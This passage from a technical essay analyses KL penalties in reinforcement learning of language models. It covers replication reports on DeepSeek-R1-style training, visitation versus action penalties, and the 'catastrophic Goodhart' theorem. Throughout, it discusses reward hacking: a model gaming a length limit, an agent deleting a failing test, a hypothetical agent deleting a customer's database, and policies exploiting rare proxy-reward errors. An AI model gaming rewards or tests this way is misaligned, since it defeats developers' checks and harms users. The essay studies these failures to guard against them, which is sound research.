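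The first argument shows that a penalty would have some effect, but not that the effect would be harmful. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, of all the policies that always answer correctly, the closest to the default in KL is the default with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct answers rescaled to sum to 1. Its KL from the default is minus the natural logarithm of the default's success rate. If the default solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that KL is 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for moving to this policy is about 0.007, while the expected reward rises from almost 0 to 1. The best policy under such a penalty would therefore almost never be wrong. If small penalties do hold models back, the cause is probably something that happens during training.

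### What still limits change

Clipping still applies when the KL coefficient is zero. Yu and colleagues raised the limit on relative increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%, because at 20% a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% is effectively unconstrained. But the limit resets with each batch, so it doesn't restrict total drift. At 28% per batch, a token's probability can go from 1% to 52% in 16 batches.

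In some training runs, clipping doesn't even restrain single steps. If the program makes only one update per batch, it computes that update while the old and new policies are still identical, so there is nothing to clip. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained this way in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, and He, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same for their main 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*.

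When He and colleagues made two or four updates per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed quickly and its test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update per batch, the model learned more slowly but performed better in the end, reaching 69.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, after 2,700 steps.

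Sampling from the current policy also slows change. The model learns only from responses it has just produced, so one update is unlikely to introduce a completely unfamiliar way of answering. However, the next batch comes from the updated model, so this slows drift without limiting its total.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so 300 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by about 0.0003. Because each update is limited, stopping after a fixed number of them also limits the total drift in the weights. No general rule converts this into a limit on how far behaviour can change.

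A right-or-wrong reward can also stop changing the model. Under GRPO, this happens on any question where every sampled response is correct. A learned score can usually go higher, so it can keep changing the model. But a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward may already be far from its default behaviour by the time it answers reliably.

### What developers report

Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that the makers of leading reasoning models concealed key details of their training. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from academic groups and developers who release their models' weights.

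DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with a KL penalty, but many of the teams that tried to replicate it left the penalty out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the projects without it, along with DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork, which are described above. The Light-R1 and Logic-RL teams kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements. NVIDIA kept it with a very small coefficient, 0.0001, in a long training run described in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025).

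Omitting the penalty was still common in 2026. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains a model to search text collections, sets both the KL and entropy coefficients to zero. *Replay, Don't Resample* (November 2026) does the same when training specialist models for 300 steps, using DAPO's clipping range and learning rate.

| Work | KL coefficient | Clipping: down / up | Learning rate | Policy updates per batch |
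|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0 | 20% / 28% | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 16 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | no effect | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| He and colleagues, baseline run | 0 | no effect | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| *GrepSeek* | 0 | 20% / 20% | $5\times10^{-6}$ | one pass |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | 20% / 40% | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 4 |

DeepSeek itself varies the strength of the penalty by domain. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The company also limits single steps by ignoring failed responses if the policy has moved too far since generating them, because learning from them can destabilise training.

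For its next model, DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain, using GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones. It then replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the student to more than ten specialists:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}).$$

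The student generates the responses, and the program computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because sampled estimates were too noisy. The loss has the same mathematical form as a KL penalty, but it measures the student's divergence from the specialists instead of from the original model, so minimising it pulls the student away from its starting point.

### Comparisons with and without the penalty

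The best-known results come from complete training recipes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues raised their model's AIME 2024 score to 50%, from 30% with ordinary GRPO. They attribute the gain to five changes, added one at a time, which do not include removing the KL term.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without a KL penalty. They measured average performance on AIME 2024 and MATH500, which test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which has hard science questions. The run without a KL penalty had the best final performance, the most stable training and the largest growth in response length. They report this comparison as curves, without a table of final scores. Leaving out the KL loss also worked best on a Llama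 3.1 model that was already fine-tuned.

Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without any KL term, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's model from the same base, and needed a tenth as many training steps. The two projects used different algorithms and data, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the KL penalty. The model also improved from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so in this case at least, training without an anchor didn't damage general knowledge.

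Jujie He and colleagues ran a cleaner test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that could already write long chains of reasoning. They trained it with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued from the same checkpoint in two runs, one with that coefficient and one with zero. In the run that kept the penalty, the KL from the original model fell rapidly toward zero and the AIME 2024 score improved little. They trained their released models without a KL penalty, but added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell to a target of 0.2.

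This result is surprising because a coefficient of 0.001 should barely change the best policy. The estimator may partly explain it. He and colleagues put $k_3$ in the loss, and its gradient weights each token by the ratio of the default's probability to the policy's, minus one. If a token's probability has fallen from 10% under the default to 0.01% under the policy, the weight is 999. Multiplying that by 0.001 gives about 1, which is as strong as the push from a typical correct answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that these huge weights make training noisy and unstable, and corrects them with the same reweighting that responses from an older policy require. Some of the evidence against KL penalties may therefore apply only to this way of computing them.

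Removing a penalty can also make training collapse. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new algorithm with GRPO on models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end of the task. GRPO needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04; without it, the error rate rose during training. But this penalty keeps the policy close to the one that generated the current batch, so it protects against reusing the batch too many times. Hu and colleagues got the same protection by using each batch for only one policy update.

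### Keeping a small penalty for long runs

The NVIDIA team accepts that a KL penalty may be unnecessary for base models, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. Its own run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already reasoned coherently. In a comparison of training methods, entropy fell sharply under GRPO with no penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did a wider clipping range and an entropy bonus that switched on when needed. The team chose the penalty and the wider clipping range, partly because the entropy bonus needed more tuning.

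The starting model can't fully explain why the NVIDIA team kept the KL penalty, because He and colleagues started from a larger model in the same family and decided against one. But they tested a coefficient ten times as large as NVIDIA's and kept the default fixed. The NVIDIA team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, so it periodically reset the default to a recent copy of the policy. The two results are compatible if a weak pull toward a recent policy helps preserve entropy while a stronger pull toward the original model holds back learning, but neither team tested the other's combination of coefficient and default.

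NVIDIA's run used about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight stages. Average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding, but these gains came from the whole recipe, not the penalty alone. Even with the penalty in place, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply when the team extended the first stage. A reset restored progress, but it both replaced the default and cleared the optimiser's memory, so it's unclear which change helped.

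Another reason to keep a small penalty is that, in theory, it preserves the default's relative probabilities of correct answers, which a right-or-wrong reward alone does not. However, Dymetman points out that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, and a small coefficient can then favour a much less varied policy.

His example has five possible responses. The default gives the three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18% of the time, and each of the two wrong ones 25%. The first policy keeps the default's proportions among the correct responses but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives one response 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the default are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second scores higher at any KL coefficient below about 0.06, which is far above the 0.001 and 0.0001 that teams training reasoning models use.

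### When the checker is wrong

Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping the KL penalty assumes that the checker is right about whatever responses the policy produces. They accept the usual reason for the penalty when the reward is a learned model, and many tasks still need a learned reward. For work that simple rules can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the language model itself as the judge, guided by written criteria, and training its judgement along with its other skills. Such a judge can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

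When a checker is imperfect, these teams try to improve it or choose problems that are easier to check. Yu and colleagues rewrote their questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer was $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, for example, the new answer is $a+b+c$. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions and proofs, and rewarded only correctness because they expected a more complicated reward to be easier to hack.

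Even when the checker is correct, a model can exploit a gap in the rest of the reward. He and colleagues tried excluding responses that hit the length limit, so that the model wouldn't lose reward for reasoning it had no room to finish. Accuracy rose among the responses that did finish, but more and more responses ran over the limit, and overall accuracy fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking. Their final recipe closed the gap by counting unfinished responses as failures, and left the KL coefficient at zero.

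Restoring the penalty might not have fixed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty can't guarantee that the policy will rarely exploit a faulty checker unless the default rarely does so and the policy stays very close to the default.

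## Does a small change in actions mean a small change in the states reached?

The insulin controller that gave slightly smaller doses differed little from the default at each step, but its patients' glucose ended up far from where the default kept it. If such cases were rare, a KL penalty on actions could replace a visitation penalty, which would remove the need to train a discriminator. When both penalties use KL, they differ by a single term.

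### The term that an action penalty leaves out

Because $\mu_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, the log-ratio of two policies' shares of visits splits into a state part and an action part. Averaging over the trained policy's visits gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_{\pi_0})+\bar K,\qquad \bar K=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

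Neu and colleagues define the left side and $\bar K$ as two separate penalties. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) splits the left side the same way, into a shift in states and an average shift in policy. An action penalty includes $\bar K$ but not the state term.

The missing term also changes what the agent learns to value. The visitation penalty subtracts $\lambda\log\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}$ from the value of a state, so the agent avoids actions that lead to states the default policy rarely visits. The action penalty does not penalize being in an unfamiliar state in itself.

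### How large the missing term can be

If a run of the policy stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, it stops at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the state-action pair at which it stops has the distribution $\mu_\pi$.

Now compare complete records of such runs under the two policies. Both face the same transition probabilities and the same stopping rule, so those factors cancel in the log-ratio and only the action probabilities remain. A run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the KL divergence between complete records is

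$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]=\frac{\bar K}{1-\gamma}.$$

The final pair is only part of the record, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence (the *data processing inequality*). Together with the identity, this gives a floor and a ceiling:

$$\bar K\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})\;\le\;\frac{\bar K}{1-\gamma}.$$

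At $\gamma=0.99$, the visitation penalty is therefore between 1 and 100 times the action penalty, depending on the environment. If the visitation penalty covers only states, its upper bound is $\gamma\bar K/(1-\gamma)$, because the last action cannot affect the last state.

### A robot that cannot climb back

A robot works on a platform. At each step it either stays or steps off, and it cannot climb back after stepping off. The default policy steps off with probability 1% per step and the trained policy with probability 2%. The two policies act alike on the ground. Let $\gamma=0.99$.

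While the robot is on the platform, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices is

$$0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.99}=0.0039.$$

A robot that leaves the platform with probability $q$ per step spends a share $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-q))$ of its discounted time there. This share is 50% for the default and 34% for the trained policy, even though few engineers would worry about a KL that small.

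The trained policy is on the platform only a third of the time, so $\bar K$ is 0.0013. The KL between state-action visits is 0.058, which is about 44 times as large but well below the ceiling of 0.131. It is below the ceiling because the robot's current state shows only whether it has stepped off, and the complete record also shows when.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a similar bound for total variation. The difference in visits satisfies

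$$d_\pi-d_{\pi_0}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(P_\pi-P_{\pi_0})\,d_{\pi_0},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities from state to state under $\pi$. The factor $(P_\pi-P_{\pi_0})\,d_{\pi_0}$ is the probability that one step of the new policy sends somewhere new, and the sum of its absolute values is at most twice the average total variation between the policies' actions. The inverse matrix follows that probability through all later steps and can magnify it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

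$$\sum_s|d_\pi(s)-d_{\pi_0}(s)|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_0}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The left side is twice the total variation, so in terms of total variation the factor is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 here. By symmetry, the average can also be taken over the trained policy's states.

| Distance between the states visited | Actual | Ceiling |
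|---|---|---|
| KL, from the action KL | 0.057 | 0.130 |
| Total variation, from action differences over the default's visits | 0.167 | 0.497 |
| Total variation, from action differences over the trained policy's visits | 0.167 | 0.332 |
| Total variation, from the ceiling on KL | 0.167 | 0.255 |

All the bounds hold, but none is tight. Those built from action differences are loose because they count every extra departure as if the robot would otherwise have stayed up for good, when under the default behaviour it would often have stepped off a little later anyway.

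Imitation learning has the same problem. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in the expert's states, can lose up to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, if it can lose at most 1 per step. An error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and spoil all the steps after it. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. An action penalty has an advantage over plain imitation because it also applies in the unfamiliar states the trained policy reaches. That doesn't help the robot, because nothing it does on the ground can get it back onto the platform.

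No fixed limit on the per-step KL would rule this out. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.2% and $\gamma$ is 0.999, the per-step KL drops to 0.0004 but the shares are still 50% and 33%. The difference in shares comes from the ratio between the rates, and if that ratio stays the same, the KL shrinks in proportion to the rates.

### Large changes in actions that leave the states alone

Suppose the robot has two buttons that do the same thing. The default presses the left one 99.9% of the time, and the trained policy presses each button half the time. The action KL is 2.76, about 700 times the per-step figure on the platform, but the two policies visit the same states.

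The state-action visitation KL is also 2.76 here, because it includes the buttons as well as the states. Only a penalty on states alone is unaffected by the change. At least when both use KL, a visitation penalty over state-action pairs is never weaker than an action penalty with the same coefficient, because it includes the full action penalty and adds a penalty for moving to new states.

Most tasks lie between the two extremes, and the effect of a small change in actions depends largely on whether mistakes last. If the robot could climb back with probability 50% per step, the two policies would spend 98% and 96% of their time on the platform instead of 50% and 34%, even though their choices on the platform, and the KL between them, would be the same as before. For tasks without discounting, *ACPO* (2023) gives a bound on the shift in long-run visits that contains the expected number of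 steps the environment takes to reach a goal state, in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent's earlier position soon stops affecting where it is, small errors have little time to build up, however long the task lasts.

### A theorem against action penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues extend the leaking-state example to an impossibility result. Their Theorem A.5 covers every penalty of the form $g(\bar D)$, where $\bar D$ is the average over visited states of any *f-divergence* between the two policies' actions (a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation), and $g$ is any strictly increasing function with $g(0)=0$. For every such penalty and every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, they construct a task with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy scores higher than the default on the penalised objective but earns a lower true reward.

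The construction has four states. For $r=0.5$ it looks like this:

| State | Default's share of visits | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 37.5% | −1 | −1 |
| 3, which leaks into 4 | 12.5% | 1 | −1 |
| 4, permanent | 12.5% | −1 | 1 |

The proxy looks accurate because of states 1 and 2, but the agent can't affect how often it visits them. Its only real choice is how fast to leave state 3, where the proxy is the opposite of the true reward. The default leaves with probability $1-\gamma$ per step and the trained policy with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ these probabilities are 1% and 2%, as in the robot example. Leaving faster raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

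The correlation of 0.5 implies a coefficient of 0.87 for the square-root chi-squared penalty on visits in Theorem 5.1, the guarantee against reward hacking. The same coefficient applied to actions gives a direct comparison:

| Penalty | Size | Proxy gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KL on actions, coefficient 1 | 0.0003 | +0.083 |
| Square root of chi-squared on actions, coefficient 0.87 | 0.025 | +0.058 |
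| Square root of chi-squared on visits, coefficient 0.87 | 0.145 | −0.062 |

The harmful policy outscores the default under both action penalties, but not under the visitation penalty. The theorem guarantees only that some harmful policy outscores the default, so a better policy might still outscore both. In this task none can, because every gain in proxy return is an equal loss in true return.

The theorem is weaker than it looks when the penalty is smooth, as plain KL is. If the agent raises its leaving rate by a tiny amount, the proxy gain is proportional to that amount but the KL is proportional to its square, so for a small enough change the gain exceeds the penalty, whatever the coefficient. A KL penalty on visits has the same weakness, and so does chi-squared without the square root. The difference between penalising actions and penalising states appears only with penalties that are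 steep at zero, as in the last two rows of the table.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix the penalty first and then choose a discount factor at which it fails. Working through their recipe for a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ gives a discount of about $1-0.18/\lambda$, which is 0.82 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.998 for a coefficient of 100. In practice, a designer knows the discount before choosing the coefficient. The visitation penalty also depends on facts about the task, but only on the correlation and the proxy's standard deviation, and neither changes with the discount in this construction. So the theorem shows that no single action penalty is safe for every horizon, but a penalty adjusted to a known horizon could still be safe.

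### Scaling the coefficient to the horizon

The adjustment works in the four-state task, where the *effective horizon* $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 steps. Multiplying the square-root penalty on actions by $\sqrt{100}=10$ raises it from 0.025 to 0.25, three times the proxy gain. The penalty then also outweighs the proxy gain from smaller increases in the leaving rate.

The ceiling on visitation KL leads to a more general guarantee. Let $B$ be the largest absolute value, in any state-action pair, of the part of the standardised proxy that the true reward doesn't predict. With $m$ for the gain in standardised proxy reward and $g$ now for the gain in true reward, as in Theorem 5.1, the proxy gain due to this part is at most $B$ times the sum of absolute differences in visits. That sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so

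$$g\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(m-B\sqrt{\frac{2\bar K}{1-\gamma}}\right).$$

Every term inside the root can be computed from an ordinary KL penalty and the discount factor. In the four-state task, $B$ is 1.5, the penalty is 0.38, and the harmful policy fails by a wide margin.

This guarantee requires $B$ to be finite and preferably small, but a blocked ramp in the traffic task could make it enormous. The visitation version with chi-squared, by contrast, needs no limit on the proxy's errors in rare states.

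A designer could try to avoid $B$ by limiting the chi-squared divergence of actions instead. If that divergence is at most $c$ in every state, the chi-squared divergence of visits is at most $c/(1-\gamma-\gamma c)$. The divergence multiplies along the run rather than adding up, so this bound becomes infinite once $c$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. The robot's move from 1% to 2% puts $c$ exactly at that value. A move to 1.5% gives a bound of 0.34, against an actual divergence of 0.04. The limit on actions also has to hold in every state rather than on average, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

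The other drawback is that the scaled penalty treats every change in action as though its effects lasted. In the earlier choice between two insulin doses, a KL coefficient of 0.5 raised the probability of the better dose from the default's 10% to 45%. Suppose this choice recurs at every step and has no lasting effects, so the states are the same under any policy. The visitation KL then equals the action KL, and the coefficient of 0.5 needs no correction. Scaling it by the horizon raises it to 50, and the agent then chooses the better dose only 10.2% of the time, barely more often than the default does.

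Achiam and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They call the penalties their theory requires "quite steep" when the discount is close to 1, so they used a hard limit instead, as trust region policy optimization does. Their experiments used a discount of 0.995, for which the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 199.

A visitation penalty measures how much the visited states have changed, so it doesn't have to assume the worst case, but it requires estimating the visit ratios.

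### Why the two penalties coincide for text

Language models are a special case, for which Laidlaw and colleagues prove two equivalences. In Lemma A.6, a whole response is one action and the prompt is the state. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the state term in the identity is zero and the two penalties are equal. This equality holds for every f-divergence.

Lemma A.7 treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. It requires that the environment is deterministic and that exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text satisfies both conditions, since appending a token involves no chance and the text itself lists every token chosen so far. The lemma then gives

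$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]=\frac{\bar K}{1-\gamma}.$$

This equals the upper bound derived above. The state contains the complete record, so looking only at the state loses no information. The two penalties differ only by the constant factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so rescaling the penalty coefficient makes them equal.

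Despite the equivalence, small changes per token can still lead a model to unfamiliar texts. For a given average action KL, the visitation KL is as large for text as any environment allows. Text training usually has no discount, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces it with the length of the response. The visitation KL matches the penalty summed over the whole response, so the equivalence doesn't cover a KL term placed in the loss, as is usual in GRPO.

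*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds how fast the drift can grow. It compares the policy that generated a text with the one in training, though the inequalities hold for any two policies. Suppose the per-token KL is at most 0.0001 and the response has 4,096 tokens. Adding up total variation token by token gives an upper bound that grows in proportion to length and reaches the maximum of 1 after about 140 tokens. Adding up the KL first and converting to total variation at the end gives an upper bound that grows with the square root of length and is only 0.45 at the last token.

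Even the better route doesn't give trust-region methods a useful guarantee for responses of this length. With a reward between 0 and 1, the classical bound allows the estimated improvement from an update to be wrong by 1,677. The tightest bound that Li and colleagues derive from KL alone reduces this to 8.2, even when the total KL over the response is only 0.01, but that is still far larger than any possible improvement, which is at most 1.

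This drift appears in real training runs. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured two probability ratios during GRPO training, again between the policy in training and the one that generated the text. The ratio for a single token stayed fairly steady along the response, but the ratio for the whole text up to that token, which is the product of all the earlier token ratios, moved further and further from 1. Their method corrects each token's update for the text before it and tightens the clipping range along the response. They report gains over GRPO of up to 48% on mathematics and 12% on coding, with more stable training. The correction uses a geometric mean of the token ratios because the exact product is too noisy, so the results support correcting for drift in general more than they support the exact formula.

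Their analysis of that noise also shows why Lemma A.7 is restricted to KL. The variance of the ratio for the whole text is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' texts. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, then after $t$ tokens

$$\chi^2=e^{t\sigma^2}-1,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\,t\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.001$, the KL rises from 0.5 after 1,000 tokens to 2 after 4,000, while chi-squared rises from 1.7 to 54. Adding up token-level chi-squared penalties would give only 4 after 4,000 tokens. The chi-squared guarantee for text therefore requires computing the divergence over whole responses, as in Lemma A.6.

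### Agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the KL penalty on actions and the state-visitation penalty to differ once developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose state is its full context, meaning the prompt and every tool call and output so far. The equivalence still holds under that definition. Tool outputs may be random, which violates the first condition of Lemma A.7, but that condition is stronger than necessary. Both policies face the same output probabilities, so these cancel, and because the state records everything that happened, two different transcripts are never the same state.

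But software users care about the repository, and many transcripts lead to the same repository. Huang and colleagues describe agents that call the same tool repeatedly, refer to files that don't exist, or introduce temporary bugs and then fix them. These detours don't necessarily make the final code less likely to pass its tests. The data processing inequality still applies, so the KL between the repositories two policies produce can't exceed the total KL of their actions, but it can be far smaller.

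Suppose training changes 20 harmless habits, such as which of two files the agent opens first, each from a 90/10 split to 50/50. Each change has a KL of 0.51, for a total of 10.2, and the final repository is the same. Suppose training also raises the probability that the agent deletes a failing test from 1% to 99%, which has a KL of 4.5. A penalty on actions is then more than twice as large for the harmless changes as for the harmful one. If the designer lowers the coefficient until the agent can change its working habits freely, the penalty for deleting the test also becomes small. A penalty on the final repository alone would be zero for the habits and 4.5 for the deletion.

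To use such a penalty, someone has to decide what counts as the outside state, such as the files but not the agent's notes, or the emails it sent but not its drafts. A discriminator then has to compare whole repositories, in which a deleted test may be one file among thousands. If the discriminator doesn't detect the deletion, the penalty for it is zero, whereas the action penalty would still be 4.5.

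## When does a small KL divergence still permit very bad behaviour?

An agent can do something terrible in 1% of its runs and still have a very small KL divergence from a default policy that almost never does it. This is true whether the KL compares actions or visited states, because KL multiplies an event's new probability by only the logarithm of how much more likely the event has become.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database in one run out of a million under the default policy and in one run out of a hundred after training, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

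$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}=0.092-0.010=0.082.$$

This KL divergence is a fifth of the one produced by raising the probability of the reduced insulin dose from 10% to 45% in the earlier example. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, since $0.01^2/10^{-6}=100$, and the largest ratio of new to old probability is 10,000.

A modest reward error can produce this policy. The best policy under a KL penalty scales default probabilities by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so deletions reach 1% if the proxy reward for them is too high by 9.2 times the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is an error of 0.92, and increasing the error by another 0.23 raises deletions to about 9%.

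### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The problem is worse if a few responses have extremely large reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

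The proof raises the probability that the error exceeds a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. For example, the error might exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the default policy and $10/t$ under the trained policy.

| Threshold $t$ | Default's chance of exceeding it | Trained policy's chance | Gain in average proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
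| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | $10^6$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | $10^8$ |

Moving a small probability $p$ above a threshold $t$ adds at least about $pt$ to the average reward. The KL is at most about $p$ times the logarithm of one over the default's chance of exceeding $t$. With an exponential tail, that logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the bound on the KL grows in proportion to the reward gain. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so a high enough threshold makes the ratio of reward gain to KL as large as one likes. If $p$ is reduced as $t$ rises so that the gain stays at 15, the KL shrinks toward zero.

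Theorem 3 extends this to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise or lower each response's probability according to its reward alone, so the KL between the two policies' responses equals the KL between their reward distributions. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays near the default's level. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

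Increasing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't help if the reward $r$ is heavy-tailed under the default policy. The supremum of the KL-penalised objective is $\lambda\log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ under the default policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the objective has no maximum.

The theorem does not show that the true reward falls. In the table's last row, the agent behaves as before in 99.999% of cases, so training has achieved almost nothing. It has done serious harm only if the rare responses are disastrous, as with the deleted database. These low-KL policies are also only one family of high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, an agent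 under a cap gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

### Light tails and independent errors

With light tails, a small KL does limit the gain. Theorem 2 shows that the average reward is then bounded for any fixed KL, and that the gain disappears as the KL goes to zero. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a specific limit for *sub-Gaussian* rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's:

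$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of the reward under the default. With $\sigma=1$ and a KL of 0.02, the gain is at most 0.2, compared with 15 for the heavy-tailed reward in the table.

A limited proxy gain could still consist entirely of error. Theorem 4 rules this out if the error is independent of the true reward as well as light-tailed. The factor $e^{U/\lambda}$ then splits into $e^{V/\lambda}$ for the true reward and $e^{X/\lambda}$ for the error, and the best policy raises the true reward as much as it would without the error. If the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's true reward grows without limit as the coefficient $\lambda$ approaches zero.

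Kwa and colleagues say the independence assumption probably fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores go to responses in that middle range, so however strict the selection on the proxy, the average true reward cannot end up above 1.

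### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a real default policy is much more like Llama than like random tokens.

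Sampling can't reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and raise average reward by about 0.026. Mroueh's formula for the KL of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the same KL would allow a designer to pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses, which would raise reward far more.

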